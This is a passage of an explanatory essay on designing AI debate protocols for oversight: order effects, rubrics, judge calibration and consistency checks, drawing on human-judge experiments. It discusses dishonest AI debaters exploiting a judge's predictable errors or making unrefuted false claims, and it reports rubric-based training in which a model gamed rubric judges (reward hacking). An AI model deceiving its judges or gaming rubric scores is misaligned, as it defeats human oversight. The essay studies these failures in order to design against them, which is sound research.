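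Random order and counterbalancing support different assumptions in the proofs. With a fresh coin toss for every judgement, a question has a single probability of a correct verdict, here 60%, as the stochastic version of debate requires. A fixed order would also give a single probability, but an unfair one. The debaters have to know that the order is random, because a defender who predicts 70%, the probability when the correct side speaks first, will be off by 10 percentage points, far more than the published protocol tolerates. Counterbalancing is closer to the deterministic version, because it tests whether the verdict stays the same when the order changes.

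Random order also helps panels if a separate coin toss sets the order for each judge. With seven judges, the majority is right 71% of the time with separate tosses and 69% with one toss for the whole panel. With 101 judges, the figures are 98% and 75%. Separate tosses turn an error that all the judges share into one that varies between them, which a majority vote can remove. As with any panel, this works only if a judge's accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is above one half.

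### Simultaneous statements

Designers can remove the second speaker's extra chance to reply by having both debaters write at the same time. In each round, both see the transcript of the earlier rounds but not the statement the other is writing. Because the two statements in a round don't reply to each other, designers can present them in either order and show the same debate to different judges in different orders.

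Simultaneous statements support the assumption that order does not influence the judge, because the two versions differ only in order. In a sequential debate, the arguments would also differ, so a change of verdict might be reasonable. Simultaneous statements don't remove the judge's recency bias, though, so designers still need to randomise or counterbalance the order of presentation.

They also slow the exchange. A debater can answer a new claim only in the next round, and claims in the last round get no answer. Both debaters face the same limit, but it may help a dishonest one more if a false claim takes one sentence and the correction takes several.

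Most of the proofs don't allow simultaneous statements either. In the three-move protocol, the challenger has to read the defender's argument before choosing a step to dispute. The designers can still ask both sides for a short statement about the disputed step and show the statements to the judge in either order.

### The order of the cases

When a judge decides several debates, the earlier ones may influence the later decisions. People who estimate a series of prices, for example, tend to shift each estimate towards their previous one. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* found that high-stakes legal decisions became more lenient as a sequence went on. The effect lasted through breaks and was stronger among more experienced decision makers, so fatigue does not explain it well and rest may not remove it.

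There is little evidence on this question. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied the order of cases in law, although order effects are well established for moral dilemmas. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking During Trials*, 60 mock jurors watched a criminal and a civil trial, and the order of the two trials did not predict their verdicts. A sample this small would have revealed only a large effect.

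The remedy is to shuffle the cases separately for each judge. Suppose that judges accept a doubtful claim 50% of the time at the start of a session and 60% at the end. If everyone sees the cases in the same order, the last claim always has the higher chance of acceptance. If each judge sees a different order, every such claim has about a 55% chance on average, and judges of the same claim are less likely to share an error caused by the case before it. Shuffling therefore brings the verdicts closer to the independent draws they are assumed to be, but one judge's verdicts can still influence one another. The only complete solution is to give each judge a single case, which is expensive if the judges need training.

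### How debate experiments with human judges have handled order

In their 2026 experiment on voting and discussion, Carro and colleagues used most of these remedies. They had the debaters write simultaneously, prepared each debate in both orders, and gave each participant only one debate, so nothing could carry over from one debate to the next. Two earlier experiments with human judges, by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), also used simultaneous statements and swapped the arguments.

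Swapping the order of the arguments protects average accuracy from position bias, but it does not measure how large the bias was. Each participant in the 2026 experiment saw one debate in one order, so the experiment could not measure how often a person's verdict would flip if the order changed. It could compare accuracy between the two orders, but with roughly 219 verdicts given after a debate and before any discussion, it could reliably detect a gap of about 18 percentage points, not a much smaller one.

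A flip rate is harder to measure than a difference in accuracy. In the example of the judge who is right 70% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, about 90 verdicts in each order would be enough to detect the difference in accuracy. Judges who read opposite orders would disagree 50% of the time, and judges who read the same order 46%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,400 pairs of each kind. An experiment on human judges should therefore start by comparing accuracy between orders. Among AI judges, Yang and colleagues found flip rates of 32% for the weakest model and 12% to 15% for a group of more capable ones.

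### Length, tone and framing

Swapping the order of the arguments removes only the advantages that depend on position. A longer or more confident argument has the same effect whether it comes first or second. Harmless filler text still swayed the more capable AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested, though much less than the weakest one. A word limit, such as the 100 words per turn in the 2026 debate experiment, deals with much of the problem of length, but there is no equally simple limit on tone. Swapping the order also leaves the framing of the question unchanged, such as when the judge has to decide whether a study is "fatally flawed" rather than whether it is sound.

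Judging both orders can give false reassurance when a bias is the same in either order. Suppose a confident tone lets the wrong side win 60% of the time, whether it is read first or second. Two judges who read the debate in opposite orders will then agree on the wrong answer 36% of the time and on the right one only 16% of the time. Similarly, in forensic psychology, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) conclude in *Bias is persistent* that controlling the order in which assessors receive case information does not protect criminal risk assessments from contextual bias.

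## Do structured rubrics make judges agree on the right answer?

A confident tone can sway judges whichever side speaks first, partly because nobody has told them what to look for. One judge may reward clear writing while another checks the quotations. A rubric is a written list of criteria that judges score one by one before reaching a verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each aspect of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which ask only yes-or-no questions. Good rubrics also anchor their scales by describing what each score stands for, so that a 1 means roughly the same to every judge.

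### One debate, scored

Suppose a debate has narrowed to whether a clinical trial assigned its patients at random. The defender says it did, correctly quotes the trial's paper as saying that patients joined the two groups "as they arrived", and adds that the groups were alike at the start. The challenger replies that the clinic alternated between giving patients the drug and a placebo, which isn't random assignment. The challenger is right, but paraphrases the paper loosely and ignores the point about similar groups.

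| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: does the paper contain what the debater cites? | No | Yes, loosely worded | Yes, exactly | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance: does the evidence show how patients were assigned? | No | It makes the debater's answer likelier | It settles the question | 1 | 2 |
| Reply: does the debater answer the opponent's main point? | Ignores it | Disputes it without evidence | Disputes it with evidence | 2 | 0 |

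The judge scores each criterion independently. This is meant to prevent a halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others.

The simplest way to reach a verdict is to add up the scores. Here the defender wins by 5 to 3, which is wrong, because points for good manners in debate outweigh the only evidence that settles the question. The alternative is the mediating assessments protocol, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Decision makers choose the criteria in advance, score each one independently on the facts, and only then discuss the decision as a whole and make an overall judgement with all the scores in view. The article advises against fixed weights but recommends putting make-or-break criteria first. If relevance were one of these, the challenger would win.

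The protocol grew out of interviews that Daniel Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit a single overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, and the average of the six predicted performance better than the old intuitive ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the scores worked best. There is much less evidence that the protocol works in business. The article describes a venture capital firm whose staff believe the protocol improved several investments, but measuring the effect will take years.

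Adding up points can also go badly wrong in practice. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, describes three AI-written judgments for a Polish professional exam. An AI judge given the examiners' criteria awarded them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

### Job interviews

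Interviews provide some of the best evidence on structure, because researchers can compare the ratings with how well people later did the job. In a structured interview, candidates answer the same questions and interviewers rate them on set scales. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that the average correlation with job performance, known as validity, is 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The most widely cited earlier estimates were 0.51 and 0.38. Validity also varies a great deal between workplaces, and for structured interviews it is probably below 0.18 in about one in ten.

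Agreement also improves with structure. A rating cannot predict much if another interviewer would not repeat it. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 111 measures of agreement between interviewers, Conway and colleagues calculated that this noise limits validity to 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones.

So structure roughly doubles the limit that noise sets on validity, and in the figures from Sackett and colleagues it slightly more than doubles validity. Less noise could therefore explain most of the improvement, though the two analyses cover different studies. In *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) tested whether less noise explains all of the improvement and found mixed support across four data sets. If it does, a rubric has much the same effect as extra judges and would help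 little on a panel that is already large.

High agreement among judges can be misleading. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis of 125 results, found an average reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sat in the same interview, but only 0.44 when they interviewed the same candidate separately. Highly structured interviews were less reliable than expected when different people conducted them separately. Judges who read the same transcript are like interviewers in the same room, so their agreement doesn't show that a second debate on the same question would lead to the same verdict.

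Interview research supports using a formula to reach the verdict. Conway and colleagues found that multiple ratings helped when a formula combined them, but found no evidence of a benefit when interviewers combined them by judgement. Huffcutt (1992), in *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, also found that formulas worked better. Scoring several specified criteria worked better than giving a single overall rating. But validity rose with standardisation up to a point, then fell.

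A debate could use both methods. The formula, with relevance as a make-or-break criterion, would give the verdict, and judges would also record an overall judgement after scoring. If the two differ, as they would in the clinical trial example without the make-or-break rule, more judges should review the case.

### Exams and legal work

In one study that Nagl reviews, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a German law exam. They had a model solution but no point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. In another German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one. If the spread is proportional to the standard deviation, the scheme removed about 69% of the variance between graders. A single grade given with the scheme would then be about as consistent as the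 average of three grades given without it.

In a 2007 review of research on rubrics in education, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby concluded that rubrics made scoring more consistent, especially if they were analytic, specific to the task, and came with worked examples or training for the raters. But a rubric did not by itself make the scores valid. According to Nagl, later studies found that graders with a rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criteria differently, so training them to use the scale matters too.

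Clear rules help most where they settle the point in dispute. Three examiners graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions, and their agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Agreement was 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit.

These studies show better agreement but cannot show that the grades were more correct, because there is no independent record of the grade a script deserves. To address this, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had an AI model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. They then asked 51 lawyers either to score the answers with expert-written rubrics or to pick the better of two answers. The answer intended to be better came out ahead in 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons based on rubric scores, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring with a rubric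 also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for direct comparison.

When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements, the gap looked even larger, with an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for direct comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. However, the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the direct comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share would lower the direct comparisons' figure from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. This adjustment may understate the advantage of direct comparison, because a thorough legal answer may have to be longer, and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

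Either way, the rubrics separated good answers from weaker ones poorly. In about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons, answers from different levels got the same score. Judges in a debate already compare two sides, and a word limit removes most of the advantage of length. It therefore seems better to keep the comparison and use the rubric to prepare for it, which Yang, Chen and colleagues also suggest as a direction for research.

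### Experts who grade AI answers

The largest body of evidence on experts comes from HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions in which physicians mark whether an answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

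Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of that 81.8% was occasion noise. The study had no group without a rubric, so the data can't show that the rubric improved agreement.

The physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question left out information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Missing information explains only a small part of the total variation, but it is easier to fix than the rest. The last step of a debate should therefore include all the context the judge needs.

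Agreement also depends on the criterion. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person, 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem, and 0.40 on endorsement.

If a criterion is wrong, judges who apply it faithfully will agree on the wrong answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with the medical guidelines they should rest on. An AI model did most of the checking, with human verification. The guidelines contradicted 28 of the criteria and contained nothing to support another 67.

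### When the rubric leaves something out

The main objection to rubrics is that they can make every judge overlook the same things. The judges then agree more, but their errors are also more correlated, which makes a panel less useful.

Suppose that without a rubric, each judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Now suppose they use a rubric that covers the decisive flaw in 80% of debates. In those debates, each judge is right 85% of the time. In the other 20%, the rubric omits the flaw, the judges concentrate on the items it lists, and each is right only 20% of the time.

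| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 70% | 72% |
| Two judges agree | 58% | 73% |
| Error correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.34 |
| Effective size of a panel of seven | 7 | 2.3 |
| Panel of seven is right | 87% | 80% |
| Two panels of seven agree | 78% | 97% |

The rubric makes a panel of seven's verdicts worse, but someone who measured only agreement, or tested only single judges, would conclude that it works. With these numbers, the rubric helps a single judge if it omits the decisive flaw in fewer than 23% of debates, but it helps the panel only if it does so in fewer than 12%. The example favors judges without a rubric by assuming that they share no errors. Real judges share some, and the more they already share, the less a rubric can worsen the panel's verdicts.

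The studies of interviews, exams and physicians measured how much people agreed, not how often they made the same errors. There is some evidence of shared errors among AI judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several AI judges identical criteria. On all seven sets of material with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Where one system made its most confident errors, the others gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The rubric may not be the cause, because AI judges make similar mistakes without one. But the survey by Chen and colleagues also reports that rubrics made AI judges more accurate on ordinary material and less accurate on material designed to fool them. Debates are closer to the second case, since one side may be trying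 to mislead the judge.

### What separate scores reveal

Defenders of rubrics can answer that separate scores reveal where judges differ. Suppose seven judges split 4 to 3 over the clinical trial. The votes alone don't show why, but the scores might show that all seven agree on accuracy and reply, and disagree only about whether participants who joined a group "as they arrived" were randomly assigned. The designers can then define the term or ask a statistician instead of collecting more votes on the whole debate.

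This works only for criteria on the list. If all the judges overlook a flaw that the rubric omits, their scores will be the same as if the flaw didn't exist. For exams, Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for anything the rubric doesn't cover, and awarding them only with a written reason. In a debate, the equivalent is to ask each judge whether anything outside the list should decide the case.

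Another remedy is to give the rubric to only some of the judges. In the example, a panel of three judges with the rubric and four without is right 85% of the time, compared with 80% when every judge uses it and 87% when none does. If the rubric omits the decisive flaw in only 10% of debates, the mixed panel is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than either of the others. A mixed panel is therefore reasonable when nobody knows how complete the rubric is. Designers can also compare the two groups' verdicts, and frequent disagreement suggests that the rubric is missing something.

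### Training against a fixed rubric

People who know what an assessor is scoring can adapt to it. Job candidates who work out which traits an interviewer is rating tend to get better ratings. AI systems can adapt far more thoroughly, because developers may train them on the rubric scores.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after rubric-based training. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but judges making an overall comparison without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Stronger judges did not prevent this, because the rubric left out qualities such as precision and brevity. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that the total score can rise during training while scores on some criteria fall, so designers should track each criterion as well as the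 total.

Changing the list of criteria from time to time would help, but no fixed list can be complete. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any finite set of criteria, the scores have no correlation with some standard of quality. That standard might be very strange, so the theorem doesn't show that a careful rubric for one narrow claim will fail. It is a better argument against using one rubric for every debate.

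Unlike ordinary training, a debate has an opponent who can point out what the rubric omits. But if judges may score only the listed criteria, the objection won't count, and a debater trained on the verdicts will learn not to raise it. The question about anything outside the list therefore has to be able to change the verdict. Designers also need a check whose results aren't used to train the debaters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger AI judge to grade the same responses at intervals during training, and measures how far the training judge overrates them. For human judges, a separate group that decides some of the debates without the rubric could serve the same purpose.

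### Criteria as smaller questions

A rubric splits a verdict into smaller questions, much as debate and amplification split a claim into subclaims. Either kind of split helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge. Suppose a judge is right about the whole question 70% of the time, and the rubric splits it into three criteria that the judge must all get right. The judge needs about 89% accuracy on each criterion to do as well as before. With 95% accuracy on each, the verdict is right 86% of the time, but with 80% it is right only 51% of the time.

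With that rubric, as with the chain of 1,000 steps, one error is enough to make the conclusion wrong. If each criterion is instead separate evidence about the same question and the majority decides, a judge who is right 80% of the time on each criterion reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time. As with larger votes over evidence, this depends on independent errors. A halo effect or a single misreading would correlate them. For example, a judge who takes "as they arrived" to mean random assignment will probably score the defender too generously on both relevance and reply. German examination law addresses a similar problem by forbidding examiners to penalise a candidate twice when one early mistake makes later steps wrong.

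Having different judges score different criteria would remove the halo effect and keep one judge's misreading from affecting the other scores. It would not solve the harder problem of combining scores that depend on the same facts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls splitting tasks into easier ones a leading approach to work that people cannot reliably check, but argues that existing protocols such as debate lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

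Nagl reports that splitting criteria into ever smaller pieces doesn't always help, and that graders agree better on yes-or-no questions than on finer scales, partly because coarse answers discard information. If a debate has already narrowed to whether one paragraph reports a particular number, there is almost nothing left to split. A rubric can still specify what the judges should do if the paragraph gives the number only as a range.

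## Can training make judges calibrated and consistent?

Two judges can follow the same rubric and still score a debate differently. If a debater's evidence makes an answer more likely but doesn't settle the question, one judge may give it 1 point for relevance and another may think it comes close enough to settling it to earn 2. Judges also differ in what they mean by "80% sure". Frame-of-reference training teaches raters to use a scale the same way by having them score examples and compare their scores with an agreed standard. Calibration training teaches people to state confidence that matches how often they are right. It can do this without changing any of their verdicts, so there is little reason to expect it to make judges agree.

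### How to score confidence

Calibration training needs a score that rewards judges for reporting their true beliefs. The obvious score, which awards points equal to the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, rewards exaggeration instead. If a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the defender is right, stating 70% earns 0.58 points on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while stating 100% earns 0.70.

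Under a strictly proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. The best-known such rule is the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the stated probability of each possible answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who calls one of two outcomes 75% likely. If that outcome happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is 1.125.

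With two possible answers, a judge who believes one of them with probability b but states q expects a score of

2b(1 − q)² + 2(1 − b)q²,

which is lowest when q = b. With a belief of 70%, the expected score is 0.42 for stating 70%, 0.50 for stating 50% and 0.60 for stating 100%. Many researchers halve the score, so that it runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2.

Suppose a judge decides 200 practice debates, stating 90% confidence in 100 of them and getting 75 right, then stating 60% in the other 100 and getting 60 right. The trainer shows the judge these figures, and the judge learns to say 75% when they would have said 90%. If nothing else changes, the calibration error falls from 7.5 points to zero and the average Brier score improves by 5%, from 0.45 to 0.43, but the judge is still right in 135 of the 200 debates.

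The Brier score also improves when a judge gets better at telling safe verdicts from doubtful ones, which is called discrimination. Another judge might also get 135 right, but with 85% confidence in half the debates and 50% in the other half. That judge is just as well calibrated and scores 0.38. Designers would learn much more from this judge because they would know which 100 debates need a second opinion.

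### What calibration training achieves

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments that trained only 24 people in total. In the first, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. They became much better calibrated, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The second experiment cut the training to three sessions and produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

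The speed of this learning suggests that people mainly learned a simple correction. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes someone who notices that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% confident, and starts saying 65% instead. A computer could make the same correction for an untrained judge, given a record of the judge's verdicts on questions with known answers. A correction learned on one subject may be wrong for another, because a judge who is overconfident about medicine may be underconfident about law.

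The kind of feedback probably matters too. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them different kinds of feedback before the last three. Feedback about calibration improved people's calibration. For judges of debates, this would mean showing them a table of their stated confidence against results, like the example above, as well as telling them who was right each time.

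The largest tests of training come from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. That is a little more than the 5% in the worked example, where the judge had been overconfident by 15 points on half of the debates. The gain is modest, but the training took less than an hour.

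However, better calibration may not explain all of this gain. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the lessons in probabilistic reasoning covered statistical models and base rates (how often similar events have happened). Base rates can make a forecast better informed, but they are less useful to a judge deciding whether a paragraph supports a claim. Collins also notes that forecasters had less than an hour of training each year. Because the training was repeated, four years of better scores don't show that a single session has a lasting effect.

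Even shorter training may help somewhat. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so some of the learning seems to have carried over to football. The study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching of similar students, and differences in motivation could explain part of the result.

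Debate depends more than forecasting does on calibration carrying over to new subjects. Forecasters eventually find out what happened, but designers want debates to settle questions whose answers nobody can look up. They have to train judges on questions with known answers and hope that the calibration lasts.

### Teaching raters to use a scale alike

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative to warning raters about common errors, which had given inconsistent results. According to *Beyond rating accuracy*, the trainer gives raters a standard for each criterion so that they will all share one idea of good performance. For the relevance criterion in a debate rubric, the trainer might show judges three statements that deserve 0, 1 and 2 points and explain why. The judges would then score a dozen more and discuss any differences from the trainer's scores.

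The evidence mostly supports this training. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt with more than four times as many studies, and concluded that the training makes ratings more accurate. In this research, though, accuracy usually means closeness to scores set by experts. If the experts have overlooked something, judges trained to match them will overlook it too.

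Training can also increase agreement without a matching gain in accuracy. In an experiment that tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, practice ratings made raters more accurate, especially with feedback. The accompanying lessons made raters agree more, but didn't make them more accurate than practice alone.

A trial among surgeons was less encouraging. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive frame-of-reference training or none, and asked them to assess trainees' suturing and knot tying using four tools. Maniar reported no significant effect of the training, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest one.

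How much training can help depends on why judges disagree. Differences in leniency explained very little of the disagreement among the HealthBench physicians or the Norwegian grant reviewers, so training that only made people equally strict would hardly have helped either group. To help more, training would have to change which evidence judges notice and how they weigh it in particular cases.

### Calibration in debate experiments

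Three experiments measured the calibration of human judges who read either a debate or the arguments of a single adviser. The adviser argued for one assigned answer, which was correct about half the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, single adviser | Calibration, debate | Calibration, single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | Error of 11 points | Error of 17 points |
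| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 78% | 80% | Error of 16 points | Error of 17 points |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 88% | 78% | Better Brier score; underconfident | Worse Brier score |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI debaters | 70.1% | 60.0% | Brier score of 0.231 | Brier score of 0.335 |

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about short science fiction stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This is also a proper scoring rule, and it penalizes confident mistakes severely. A judge who assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer loses 4.3 points, compared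 with 1.3 points at 60%. The judges saw the correct answer after each debate and competed on a leaderboard, but their pay didn't depend on their scores.

Even with these incentives, the judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. In debates between people, when they were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in these debates but overconfident with a single human adviser.

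Confident mistakes lowered the judges' scores. Judges of the human debates averaged about −0.8, leaving out the penalty for length. A judge with the same 84% accuracy who stated 84% confidence every time would have averaged −0.63. Nobody could have known the right figure in advance, but the comparison suggests that the judges lost more through miscalibration than they gained by varying their confidence. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges.

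In a third of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, which left the debaters no chance to respond. Getting all of these verdicts right would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 89%. Training could also teach judges to wait for another round, though a rule requiring them to wait would be simpler.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and gave its judges calibration training. Thirty paid workers first answered 24 practice questions, then saw the correct answers and a Brier-type quadratic score. Many of them concluded that being as confident as possible every time would maximise their score. This is a mistake under a quadratic score, though it would be the right strategy if points equalled the probability given to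 the correct answer. A proper scoring rule therefore works only if people understand it or have enough practice to learn from the results.

Khan and colleagues removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and had them all play an online calibration game for one to two hours. In the main experiment, where the judges received no feedback, they were underconfident in debates. In debates without live questions from the judge, they stated at least 75% confidence 65% of the time, and were right in 94% of those cases. Their accuracy across all of these debates was 88%, so they must have been right in about 77% of the rest, where they never stated more than 70% confidence.

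It is unclear how much of this the game explains, because every judge played it. The judges also couldn't state a confidence above 95%, which by itself prevents some overconfidence. Before the main experiment, Khan and colleagues had also reduced the group from 30 to 21, partly by removing those who agreed least with the others. Ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order here as ranking them by accuracy, but on questions that most people get wrong, removing those who agree least would remove the best judges.

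The third experiment tested people with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

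These figures fit the halved version of the Brier score, in which someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges did worse than that after hearing a single adviser and slightly better after a debate. But a judge with the same 70.1% accuracy as the debate judges who said 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Most of the overconfidence was in verdicts with more than 80% confidence, which a designer would be most inclined to accept without checking.

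Whether judges hear a debate or a single adviser may matter as much as training does. In the experiment with human debaters, everyone had the same incentives and feedback, but calibration error was 6 points lower with a debate. With the weaker AI debaters of 2023, the gap was only 1 point, so the benefit probably depends on having an opponent who can expose a bad argument. A trial that randomly assigned some judges to calibration training and had all of them judge the same debates would show what training adds.

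### What calibration is worth in the proofs

In the deterministic proofs, one doubtful step can make an honest debater lose. A well-calibrated judge who can recognise such a step would state about 50% confidence, and the designers could then send the step to an expert instead of accepting a nearly random verdict. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of filter works on reading questions, and Carro and colleagues also found that confident verdicts were more often right.

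Abstention also changes the debaters' incentives. If an undecided debate counts as a draw, a debater who expects to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide a debate only when one side has proved its point. This protects against false claims that nobody can refute in time, but it gives up much of the power of debate, because an opponent's failure to refute a claim no longer counts as evidence for it.

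A panel can also weight each vote by the judge's stated confidence, as long as that confidence is accurate. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Two of them agree and state 70%, while the third disagrees and states 95%. If each vote is weighted by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stated confidence, the overconfident judge outweighs the other two by 2.9 to 1.7, even though the other two are right in 70% of such cases. Weighting can work with well-trained judges. Khan and colleagues pooled several verdicts on each question, and votes weighted by confidence were the most accurate of the methods they tried, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling also made up for occasional weak arguments by the honest side.

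Calibration helps less with the proofs that use probabilities. In stochastic debate, the defender has to predict what share of people would call a study flawed. A calibrated judge's confidence instead describes how likely the verdict is to be correct. If the study is flawed, 75% of people might say so, with an average confidence of 90%. Stated confidence is also far too coarse. Khan and colleagues let their judges answer only in steps of 5 points, while the protocol's tolerance is a sixth of a percentage point at best. In prover-estimator debate, an AI system supplies the probabilities, and the human judge's answer only settles the final bet.

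Calibration matters more directly if the judge's stated probability determines the debaters' reward. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's side. An honest debater therefore scores much worse when the judge is 95% sure of the wrong answer than when the judge is 60% sure of it. If developers trained AI debaters on such scores, overconfident judges would distort the training most when they were wrong.

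A judge is calibrated only for a particular mix of questions, and in a debate the debaters help choose the mix. Suppose a judge is 90% confident about each of 100 steps in an argument and is right about 90 of them. A dishonest challenger who can predict the judge's mistakes will dispute one of the other ten, and the judge will be 90% confident and wrong. Practice debates therefore need debaters who are trying hard to mislead the judge. Otherwise the judge will learn how often they are right about ordinary questions, and report the same confidence on questions an opponent has picked to fool them.

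### Two calibrated judges who disagree

Suppose a statistician and a lawyer each judge the same 100 debates, and each states 70% confidence every time. Each is right in 70 debates, so both are perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score. But the statistician's mistakes are all in debates that depend on the wording of a document, and the lawyer's are all in debates that depend on statistics, so they reach opposite verdicts in 60 debates.

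If they had instead made their mistakes in the same 30 debates, they would always have agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed in about 42 debates. They would have been perfectly calibrated in every case, because calibration compares each judge with the truth, not with the other judge.

The same goes for one judge on two different days. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence might give identical verdicts on a second reading, for a repeatability of 1, or might give independent verdicts that each have a 70% chance of being right, for a repeatability of 0.58. To find out whether training has made judges more like a fixed oracle, designers have to give them the same debates again.

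Feedback on overall calibration would not help the statistician or the lawyer, because both are already calibrated overall. Feedback broken down by type of debate would show each judge where they go wrong. If the statistician then stated low confidence in debates about wording, and the lawyer stated low confidence in debates about statistics, the designers could follow the more confident judge and be right in all 60 disputed debates. Frame-of-reference training might achieve more if it taught each judge to check what the other already checks.

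## What do consistency checks catch, and what do they miss?

A consistency check compares a judge's answers with one another instead of with a known truth. The simplest one is to give judges the same debates again. If a judge rules for the defender the first time and for the challenger the second, one of the verdicts must be wrong. Because consistency checks need no answer key, they are useful for debates about questions whose answers nobody can look up.

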